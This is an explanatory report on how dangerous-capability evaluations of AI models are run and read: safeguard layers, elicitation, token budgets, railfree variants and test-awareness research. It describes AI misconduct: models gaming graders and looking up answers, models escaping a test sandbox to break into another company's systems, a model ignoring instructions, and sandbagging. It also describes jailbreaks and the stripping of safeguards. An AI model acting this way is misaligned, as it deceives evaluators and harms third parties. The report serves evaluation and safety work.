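# Reporting Dangerous-Capability Evaluations of Closed and Open-Weight AI Models

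## What these tests measure and how safeguards affect the result

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, or help a person do it. Most of these tests concern biological and chemical weapons or cyberattacks, but some cover other abilities, such as automating AI research. Developers test their own models. Government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, also run tests. The results usually appear in a model report, which a developer publishes with a new model and often calls a system card or model card.

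These tests measure what a model can do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this from a model's propensity to do harm and proposes different tests for each. A perfectly obedient model can still be dangerous because it also obeys malicious users. How dangerous it is depends partly on the user. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of a model that may explain uranium enrichment but does not supply centrifuges or fissile material. The explanation is of little use to a novice but possibly quite useful to a state that already has a civilian nuclear industry.

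### Origins, and the decisions that depend on the results

Dangerous-capability evaluations are only a few years old. Before the wider release of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, a team called ARC Evals tested whether the models could self-proliferate, which would mean breaking out of their local environment, earning money and running more AI systems on computers they had paid for. OpenAI and its outside testers also tested GPT-4 on hacking operations and on buying certain chemicals. Shevlane and colleagues, who described this work, argued that developers should use such results to decide whether to start a training run, whether to release a model and how tightly to secure it.

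In 2023, ARC Evals (now METR) introduced the idea of a written company policy that ties test results to actions, and Anthropic piloted the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies as of December 2025.

Most of these policies work through capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger protections. One example is the ability to give a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. If tests indicate that a model has reached a threshold, the developer is supposed to guard the model more closely against theft and add safeguards before release. Of the twelve policies that METR compared, nine had such thresholds, nine set conditions for stopping a release,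 and eight set conditions for stopping development altogether. A test result can therefore delay a product that the company running the test usually wants to ship, which is one good reason for outsiders to care about how the company ran the test.

### Kinds of test

The simplest tests are knowledge questions, often multiple choice, on subjects such as virology or chemical synthesis. They are inexpensive to run and easy to score, but a model that picks the right answer may still be unable to guide someone through the practical work.

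In agentic tasks, the model has tools, such as a command line, and works through many steps on its own. ExploitBench, a typical example, contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each one, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The benchmark scores progress using 16 markers, from reproducing a crash to executing arbitrary code. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, captured 21.4% of the available markers.

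Simulated networks are a longer form of agentic task. Evaluators build a mock organisation's computer system, and the model has to chain several attacks together to reach a target inside it. Security evaluators often set tasks of varying difficulty. For example, Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* combined short technical tasks, multi-stage attack scenarios and open-ended searches for flaws in real software.

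Human uplift studies compare how people perform a task with a model and with ordinary tools such as internet search, often assigning participants to the two groups at random (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025, *STREAM (ChemBio)*). Results can differ sharply between planning a task and carrying it out. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (If one in five of the internet group had succeeded, just over half of the model group would have.) But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of model access on whether people completed the physical work. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

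### Closed models, open weights and two layers of safeguards

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. People can use a closed model only through an interface its developer controls, such as a chat app or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Many people call these models open source, but this is usually inaccurate because developers tend not to release the training code and data.

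Some developers of closed models offer access partway between closed and open weights by letting customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) without giving them the weights. Developers moderate these services, but *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which researchers readily got around the moderation and restored unsafe behaviour.

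Safeguards come in two layers. Model-level safeguards are part of the weights: the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and every copy includes that training. System-level safeguards sit outside the weights and include account monitoring, bans, and classifiers (second, usually smaller models) that block dangerous inputs or outputs. Evaluators can often switch off one layer and leave the other in place, as CAISI did when it compared GLM-5.2 with closed American models. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with system-level safeguards disabled. Every model kept its model-level safeguards throughout. For the separate safeguard tests, CAISI used the closed models as the public gets them and GLM-5.2 with no added system-level protection, since a person who runs it at home would have none.

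Releasing a model's weights affects the layers of safeguards differently. System-level safeguards are no longer useful after release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can trivially disable a filter published alongside the weights. The developer also can no longer monitor use centrally or recall the model. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

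Model-level safeguards remain in place when a model is downloaded, but a determined user can remove them through fine-tuning or abliteration, a direct edit to the weights that takes out the refusal behaviour. Casper and colleagues write that a user can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the realistic aim is to make removal onerous. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users will lack the skill or the motive. The concern is the few who have both, since one skilled person can share the modified copy with everyone else.

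Developers can also filter hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls this the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. However, Casper and colleagues cite a study that found one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Unlike refusal training, which leaves the model's ability intact, filtering reduces the ability itself when it works, so its effect should appear even in a test with all refusals and classifiers removed.

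### Three questions and one score

Dangerous-capability evaluations can address three different questions: what the model could do without safeguards, what the public product will do for a user, and what someone with the weights could make the model do. The answers can differ widely, but readers often take a single score as the answer to all three.

| Version tested | Tasks refused or blocked | Tasks solved | What the result describes | Threat it fits |
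|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only variant, classifiers off | 0 | 60 | The model with nothing in its way | Jailbreak |
| Public product | 75 | 15 | What an ordinary user gets | Ordinary misuse |
| Stolen copy, with further training on hacking | 0 | 70 | What a holder of the weights can reach | Theft or release of weights |

A helpful-only variant is a version of the model without refusal training, which developers make for testing. Suppose it attempts all 100 tasks in a test and solves 60. In the public product, classifiers block 50 of the tasks and the model refuses another 25. It attempts the remaining 25 and, if these are of average difficulty, solves 60% of them, or 15. Bowen and colleagues use the common terms for these two conditions, pre-mitigation (before safeguards) and post-mitigation (after safeguards). Now suppose someone steals the refusal-trained weights. Removing the refusals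 brings the score back to about 60, and then training the model on hacking exercises and giving it better tools raises the score to 70. A less skilled thief might damage the model and end up below 60.

Which number matters depends on the attacker. The 15 applies to someone who types a harmful request into the product and gives up when it refuses. Someone with a reliable jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the safeguards, can approach 60. The gap between the two numbers matters only to the extent that the safeguards hold, and such safeguards have a poor record against people who try hard. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that one large competition in 2025 found more than 60,000 successful exploits against 19 AI systems in commercial use. If the model is open-weight, nobody has to steal the weights, so the last row of the table describes what any capable downloader can do from the day of release.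 The row for the public product describes only the developer's own hosted service.

A score of 15 may support selling access through a monitored interface, but it does not support publishing the weights. Bowen and colleagues want companies to report results both with and without safeguards. They also note that a model that complies with dangerous requests may still be safe to deploy if it lacks the ability to help.

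Many real results fall between the rows because the evaluators removed some safeguards and kept others. If the evaluators in the invented example had switched off the classifiers but kept the refusal training, the model would have refused 25 tasks, attempted 75 and solved 45. That score describes neither the product nor the model's full ability. CAISI's capability scores come from this kind of setup. The effect of the remaining refusals depends on the model and the task. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building working attacks but don't state any malicious intent. Its refusal training therefore probably made little difference to its ExploitBench score.

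For other models, safeguards can determine the result. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that testers could not finish a cyber benchmark on it, while GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks they set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. It would be a mistake to conclude from a blank or low score that Opus 4.7 is bad at hacking.

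A model's result on one of these measures is probably not enough to predict the others with any confidence. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological hazards and scored three things separately: what each model knew, how well the deployed service resisted repeated manipulation, and how usable the harmful content was when the model complied. The correlations between the three ran from about 0.33 to 0.56. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted manipulation, and the services that resisted best did not give less usable answers when they complied. Twelve models is a small sample, so the exact correlations mean little. More usefully, the study found that some providers dropped requests silently, at a rate of up to 78.6%. An outside tester who counted those drops as refusals would be attributing the filter's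 effect to the model.

### Why a result is a lower bound on ability

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a failure shows only that the model failed with the prompts, tools and number of attempts the evaluators gave it. Someone else may get better results from the same model. Even a prompt that mostly prescribes the format of an answer can affect scores. CAISI used such a prompt, supplied by Z.ai, in its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2 and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. Shevlane and colleagues recall a larger gain that took longer to find: GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps could significantly improve its performance.

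In guidelines for evaluators, METR (2024) classed ethical refusals as "spurious" failures, like software bugs, because a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove them. METR told evaluators to fix such failures or count the run as a success. Tests may still miss some of a model's abilities after this, so in a companion report METR (2024) suggested adding a safety margin to the measured score. The margin would allow for improvements that the developer might make before the next round of tests, or that outsiders might make with stolen weights.

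A model that can tell it is being tested may also understate its harmful abilities, a behaviour researchers call sandbagging. Partly for this reason, the *Singapore Consensus* concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

Tests of safeguards are one-sided in the same way. Bowen and colleagues observe that whatever harm testers extract from the public product is a minimum, because nobody can try every jailbreak. In the invented example, a tester with better jailbreaks might raise the result from 15 to 30 without any change in the model.

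A test score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the test is sound. A model may have seen the answers in its training data, or it may cheat. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. A high score from that run would be weak evidence that the models could do the tasks, though the break-in was itself strong evidence of hacking ability. Even a valid lower bound on ability does not establish a minimum for harm, because the people who wrote better virus protocols with a model's help would still have needed materials, a laboratory and practical skill.

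When a model is tested against a capability threshold, underestimating its capabilities is the more serious error. If weak testing places a model below the threshold, the developer never applies the stronger protections, and it cannot add them after an open-weight release. Only seven of the twelve company policies in METR's comparison included an intention to test models in a way that does not underestimate their full capabilities.

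## Drawing out the most a model can do

Elicitation is the work evaluators do to get a model's best performance before they record a score. It covers prompts, tools, the computing budget and sometimes extra training. Most of it is routine engineering, and some of it takes almost no effort.

### Checking the setup and the prompt

Evaluators who run an open-weight model on their own computers can lower its performance with a wrong setting and not notice. To guard against this with GLM-5.2, CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings and ran the compressed version of the weights that Z.ai seems to serve to users. It then reran two question-and-answer benchmarks and reproduced Z.ai's published scores. This check takes little effort and catches gross faults, but matching scores on short questions do not rule out a fault that appears only after hours of tool use.

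The prompt that made a 5–10% difference to GLM-5.2's mathematics scores is just an instruction to give an explanation, a short final answer and a confidence rating. With it, GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5% and 98.6% on three sets of high-school competition problems. At that level, a drop from 98% to 90% means five times as many errors. The prompt contains no mathematical guidance, so part of the difference may come from correct answers that the grader did not recognise.

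### Tools and scaffold

For longer tasks, a model needs a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. In a common simple design called ReAct, the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. One general scaffold for every model makes scores easier to compare, but a scaffold built for a particular task may improve the model's performance. CAISI used a ReAct scaffold and notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It attributes the difference to its system prompt, scaffold and token budget.

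Developers have more reason to choose whichever setup works best. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's Hugging Face page for the successor to GLM-5.2, lists a different setup for each benchmark. Z.ai ran one coding test in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and another in the mini-swe-agent scaffold, with a six-hour limit for each. Such scores are probably closer to the model's best, but it is harder to tell how much of a score is due to the scaffold.

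A scaffold for long tasks must also deal with the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. One solution is compaction, in which the model summarises the earlier steps when the window is nearly full and continues from the summary. Without this or something similar, a large budget is of little use because the window fills up before the budget is used.

### The token budget

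Evaluators usually limit how many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, a model can use in a run. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of raising that limit. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), ran six models on five benchmarks with limits well above the usual ones, and let the models submit answers repeatedly within a run.

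| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
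| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and FrontierMath had only twelve problems in this study. The gains on the software benchmarks were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an improvement of about 25% on those two benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, but a much larger one still made almost no difference. Extra tokens seem to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

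Models solve more hacking tasks when they have larger token budgets. AISI and Irregular both gave models unusually large budgets on their private cyber tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that might go from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. That is five or six points for each of about 4.6 doublings, so another five points would require around 100 million tokens.

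At the 50-million limit, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Running a suite of 71 tasks five times each would cost around $3,500 per model. That is cheap for a decision about whether to release a frontier model, but the cost rises quickly if evaluators also compare several scaffolds or versions of the model.

The token budget also affects estimates of a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the best models on AISI's cyber tasks, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The higher figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours. The trend in time horizons over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A low budget can therefore understate both a model's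 ability and the rate of progress.

### Repeated attempts

A model that fails a task once may solve it on the next try. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1 and five attempts, that chance is about 41%.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 5 | At least one success in 10 | At least two successes in 5 |
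|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 8% |
| 30% | 83% | 97% | 47% |
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% | 81% |

The choice between reporting the mean and the best attempt depends on whether the attacker can recognize a failure and try again. A hacker can usually do both, so the chance of at least one success is the more relevant figure. A novice who asks a model for a virus protocol ten times may have no way to tell which of the ten answers is good, so the mean is a better measure of the risk. The mean also fits an attacker who gets only one try, for example because a failed break-in would alert the target.

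The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that every task is equally hard for the model, and neither is usually true. Suppose a model averages 10% on a benchmark of ten tasks. If it has a 10% chance on every task, it will solve about four of them at least once in five attempts at each. But if it always solves one task and never solves the other nine, it will still solve only one.

Real benchmarks fall in between. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that one long attempt solved 41.7% of questions on average, while ten shorter attempts with the same total budget solved 60.6% at least once. If each attempt had a 41.7% chance of solving every question, ten independent attempts would have solved more than 99%. The smaller budget per attempt explains some of the shortfall, but much of it is probably due to questions that the models almost never get right. On FrontierMath,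 three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Evaluators who can run only one of the two should probably try both on a few tasks first.

Even five failed runs are weak evidence that a model cannot do a task. A model with a 10% success rate will fail five times in a row 59% of the time, and one with a 45% success rate will still do so about one time in twenty. To guard against lucky successes, McFadyen and colleagues count a model as capable of a task only if it solves the task in at least two of five runs.

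Some scaffolds let a model submit several answers within one run and tell it whether each is correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. The feedback is realistic for hacking, where the computer shows whether an attack worked, but less so for open-ended expert questions. Even in the runs without feedback, the main analysis gave credit if any submission was right. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the solve rate on most benchmarks. An ordinary user, who would not know which answer to keep, should expect a solve rate closer to the lower one.

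### Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3

In October 2026, Irregular published tests of GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). In those three, it got into internal services through a compromised application, moved between machines and extracted the target data. GLM-5.2 had completed none of the scenarios, but Irregular found that it often finished the early stages of an attack, which a benchmark that records only complete success would have missed.

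"At least once" is a best-attempt measure. The press accounts of the study do not give the number of attempts per scenario, so the three successes cannot be converted into a success rate. The result shows that GLM-5.3 can carry out some long attacks from start to finish. It is much weaker evidence about how reliably the model can do so, or about the ten scenarios the model did not complete.

In Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 developed working exploits for software vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts and Anthropic's Mythos in 14%, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). If the attempts were independent and the vulnerabilities equally hard, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 47% for GLM-5.3 and 53% for Mythos. Irregular's results suggest a wider gap with the best closed models, since OpenAI's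 GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment. However, the scenarios in the two assessments were not identical, and building one exploit is a much shorter task than taking over a network.

Irregular also looked at how GLM-5.3 found vulnerabilities that evaluators had added to open-source code. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Pogorelec describes, the model relied partly on code it had reconstructed from memory. A model that remembers the original code can look for what has changed. That would help much less with a real vulnerability that was in the code all along, so the score probably overstates the model's ability to find undiscovered ones. Cutting off internet access does not solve the problem, because the model learned the code in training.

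Using memory broke no rules in those runs. In separate tests, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but it repeatedly did and reached correct answers that way. None of this is a strong reason to doubt the three completed attacks. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which describes the scenario suite, explains that the company builds each simulated network from scratch and keeps it private so that models cannot have seen the solution.

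### Reading transcripts for false failures and cheating

Evaluators can rarely tell from the score alone whether a model failed because the task was too hard or succeeded by finding the answer online, so they have to read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of each run. AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts in a case study, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, and found refusals and problems using tools, the kind of spurious failures that METR tells evaluators to fix.

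Cheating raises a model's score, and agents that can run code and use the internet have many ways to cheat. CAISI divides cheating into solution contamination, where the model finds information that reveals the answer, and grader gaming, where it exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring. CAISI found both in its own records. Some models looked up walkthroughs of hacking challenges online. Others crashed a server with a crude flood of traffic instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability, or wrote code that worked only for the benchmark's particular tests.

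Before discarding these runs, evaluators should decide what they want to measure. An attacker would be happy for a model to find a published exploit online. But a run in which the model finds a walkthrough for the exact test challenge doesn't show how well it would do on targets that have no walkthrough.

Reading every transcript by hand takes too long when a single run can fill dozens of pages. A small sample may also miss rare cheating. If a model cheats in 1% of runs, a random check of 50 transcripts has a 61% chance of finding no cases. CAISI therefore had AI models score the transcripts against a list of known ways to cheat on each benchmark, and people confirmed the cases of successful cheating that CAISI reported. This method is much faster, but the reviewing model may overlook a trick that isn't on the list.

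### Models that recognise a test

These steps assume that the model tries to do well even if it recognises the test. Current models are fairly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked them which were which. The main measure is how often a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, with 0.5 equal to guessing. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three closed-model families.

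The researchers got these figures by asking models directly whether a conversation was a test. A model in the middle of a task might never make that judgment. Models also often mistake real use for a test. In a side experiment, six models judged transcripts of real use, and about half of their verdicts were "test". A model that holds back in tests and takes every conversation for a test would also hold back with real users, so its test scores would be less misleading.

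The evidence is mixed on whether models that recognise a test act on that recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites two studies from the same year. One found that when reasoning models mention being tested, it has little effect on their behaviour. The other found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently. Even so, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. That assessment concerned how the model tends to behave, though, and good behaviour is easier to fake in a test than a working exploit.

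A model may sandbag on capability tests, meaning that it deliberately underperforms. Most of the evidence on detecting this comes from models that researchers trained to underperform. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team built five models, some of which hid their abilities, and another team tried to identify which ones did. Prompting did not reliably bring out the hidden abilities, but fine-tuning consistently did, even with one correct demonstration of the task. Fine-tuning also raised the scores of some honest models, so an improvement after training does not prove that a model was sandbagging. Evaluators who only want to measure what a model can do can use the higher score either way.

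*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports similar results from editing a model's internal activity to match a reference from honest answers. In eleven models trained to hide an ability behind a password, this recovered 94–101% of the lost performance. Both methods need more access than outside testers of closed models usually have. It is also uncertain how well either would work on a model that had learned on its own to hide its abilities, since researchers know exactly what they hid in their test models.

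### Deciding when to stop

The most direct stopping rule for evaluators is to raise the token budget until the score stops improving. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it and convert the difference into points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat a rate below one point as a plateau. A score that rises from 40% at 5 million tokens to 40.6% at 10 million is improving at 0.6 / log10(2), or about two points per tenfold increase, so the evaluators should raise the budget further.

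This rule is strict, because on the study's 71 cyber tasks, with five runs each, two successes in the second half of the budget would be enough to count as continued improvement. All ten models tested on those tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even those unusually large budgets gave only a lower bound on what the models can do. AISI is working on a related rule, the "minimum informative budget", which would check whether extra tokens still let the model solve new tasks.

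Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task. If each attempt costs $2 and one succeeds, the cost per success is $20. At $5 each, five succeed, and it falls to $10. At $10 each, six succeed, and it rises to about $17. AISI suggests looking for the budget where this cost is lowest. That works well for estimating what an attack would cost a criminal who watches expenses, but it is a poor stopping rule for a capability threshold. In this example, testing would stop at five successes even though the model could manage six, and a government might be willing to pay for the sixth.

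The right token budget therefore depends partly on the attacker. A few million tokens may be enough to test what an attacker with little money could do, while a well-funded group calls for budgets near the point where performance levels off, several scaffolds and probably fine-tuning. Evaluators should also have read enough transcripts to know that most of the remaining failures are due to the model rather than the test setup.

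Even then, a plateau applies only to the scaffold that produced it. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple design throughout and warn that other designs might get more from the same models. A reliable way to predict high-budget results from lower-budget runs would make thorough testing much more affordable, but nobody has one yet.

Sometimes a test is too easy to show the most a model can do. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite, even with only 2.5 million tokens. More elicitation on those tasks would reveal almost nothing about how much more the models can do, so the evaluators need harder tasks to measure that.

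## Switching off the safeguards of a closed model for testing

A larger token budget does not help with a task that a classifier blocks or the model refuses. Anyone testing a closed model therefore needs to know which safeguards are on, and should have some of them switched off if possible. Outside evaluators often have little choice, because only the developer can switch them off.

### The options

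| What the evaluator tests | Who can get it | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | Anyone with an account | How much help an ordinary user gets | What the model can do for someone who gets past the safeguards |
| Same model, classifiers off | Evaluators the developer invites | Whether the model itself refuses, and its ability on tasks it accepts | Its ability on tasks it refuses |
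| Helpful-only or railfree variant | The developer and a few trusted evaluators | Ability on dangerous tasks | How well any safeguard works |
| Any version, on harmless proxy tasks | Anyone who can write good proxies | Ability on related tasks | Whether that ability carries over to the dangerous task |

A test of the public product often measures the safeguards more than the model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI released the model to a limited group of organisations in June 2026. SecureBio used BioTIER, a set of biology prompts that range from harmless to high-risk. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model answered 99% of the harmless prompts and refused 66% of the high-risk ones. The best models refuse over 90% of the latter.

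With the classifiers off, an evaluator can see how often the model itself refuses. Sometimes it refuses so rarely that this version is enough to measure its ability. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 without classifiers for a week in April 2026. The model refused no questions on two of the four knowledge tests, 0.1% on another and 4.9% on the last. But it often refused on most of the nine protein-design tasks, and SecureBio found it difficult to conclude much from the few remaining runs.

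Tasks like these call for a railfree variant, SecureBio's other name for a helpful-only model. The railfree GPT-5.6 Sol set a record on a test of evading DNA-synthesis screening, the checks companies run on orders for custom DNA. The safeguarded launch candidate refused that test outright, so SecureBio needed the railfree variant to get a score. The label sometimes covers only one domain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one of the variants SecureBio tested as "bio-railfree", and such a model may still refuse to help with hacking.

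Few people get to use a railfree model because it is dangerous to hand out. OpenAI invited two experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for biological threats out of a railfree variant of GPT-6.2 Astra. They worked in a secure environment and used short, open-ended prompts, like those of an attacker without specialised knowledge. The experts concluded that the model struggled to combine known concepts into creative or novel threats. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of the exercise, which gives this overall verdict but no specific findings. The verdict is reassuring, but it is the judgment of two people, and outsiders cannot check it.

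An evaluator who can't get a version with the safeguards switched off can test the model on something harmless that requires similar skills. OpenAI uses such proxies even though it has helpful-only models. Its Critical threshold for biology covers helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. To test for this, OpenAI asks models to predict, among other things, how mutations change the function of SHP2, a well-studied human protein. The laboratory results are unpublished, so the model cannot have memorised them.

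OpenAI points out that the SHP2 task is more constrained than designing something new, and argues that a low score may therefore indicate limited ability at the dangerous task. This reasoning is fairly good if the evaluators tried hard to get the model's best performance. A high score would be harder to interpret, since a model might be good at predicting mutations in one protein but poor at designing a pathogen.

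### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much evaluators can learn by testing several configurations of one model. SecureBio got access on October 26, 2026, and gave OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI sent updated launch candidates on November 6. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the model's public release, and published a summary on December 2.

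The variants shared a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from one point in training, but had different safeguards. One had the biological classifiers off, and OpenAI later supplied an updated version of it. Another, the railfree variant, had neither classifiers nor refusal training for biology. Three more had the full safeguards of the public product.

The early variant with classifiers off scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. The test has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Someone guessing at random on four statements would be right one time in 16, so the experts' 21.6% is well above chance.

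The model also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, an updated version that is harder to solve with shortcuts, so test-taking tricks probably don't explain much of its lead over the experts. Both scores were about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra's. The new model did slightly better than its predecessor on a test about human pathogens but worse on molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio saw no distinct step change in biological ability.

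For the agentic tasks, SecureBio reported results from the railfree variant. In one benchmark, an agent must rebuild biological AI tools from the scientific papers that describe them. The variant reached 77.9% to 106.6% of the published performance, depending on the task. On Advanced Screening Evasion, which tests whether an agent can get around DNA-synthesis screening, it scored 69.8%. The railfree GPT-6 Astra had scored 72.8%.

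SecureBio graded GPT-6 Astra on both the quality of its strategy and whether the fragments evaded screening. One response received full marks on both, but expert reviewers questioned its efficiency and reliability and were unsure whether it would work in practice. A score of 69.8% therefore does not mean that seven in ten attempts would get someone dangerous DNA. The approach that the railfree GPT-5.6 Sol found was already known and inconvenient to carry out. The benchmark shows that these models can do a substantial part of the computational work, which is only one step towards a weapon.

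SecureBio's most important finding was that the early GPT-6.2 Astra variant refused only 2.1% of requests in the screening-evasion test, while earlier pre-release models with classifiers off had refused all of them. In some cases, the variant replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then helped with the evasion. SecureBio notes that the substitution reduces the direct risk, but that a user could still apply the help to a dangerous sequence. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied the updated variant, which refused 100% of the requests.

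### What one configuration would have hidden

| Configuration | Screening-evasion requests refused | What a tester might conclude from this alone |
|---|---|---|
| Full safeguards (three versions) | 100% | The protections work |
| Classifiers off, early variant | 2.1% | The model has almost no protection on this task |
| Classifiers off, updated variant | 100% | Refusal training covers this task |
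| Railfree | 0% | The model can do much of the task (69.8%) |

A tester with only the public product would have missed both the fault and OpenAI's fix, because the classifiers blocked every request and the refusal rate was 100% before and after. The railfree score would also have been misleading. It was three points lower than GPT-6 Astra's, so a reader could have inferred that the risk had fallen slightly, when one of the two layers of protection had almost disappeared.

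The result for the early variant would also have been misleading on its own. If SecureBio had stopped after its preliminary findings on October 30, it would have described a weakness that OpenAI fixed before release.

The missing layer of model refusals matters because attackers can sometimes get past classifiers, and developers switch classifiers off for some trusted customers. If a jailbreak gets 10% of dangerous requests past the classifiers and the model refuses 2.1% of those, 9.8% of all dangerous requests still get help. If the model refuses 90% of them instead, only 1% do. This calculation assumes that the two layers fail independently, which is optimistic because a request that looks innocent enough to fool a classifier has a good chance of fooling the model too.

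Even if a model refuses every request in a test, some people may still get help from it. If a model refuses all 50 requests, its true rate of compliance with similar requests could still be almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. People who want a dangerous answer will also try different wording. In the GPT-5.5 assessment, SecureBio's experts sometimes weakened refusals by framing a request as benign, even though jailbreaking was not their focus.

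OpenAI found related problems in its own tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's statement that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. Refusal behaviour can evidently weaken from one model to the next, so evaluators shouldn't assume that a new model is as well protected as its predecessor.

### The arithmetic of refusals

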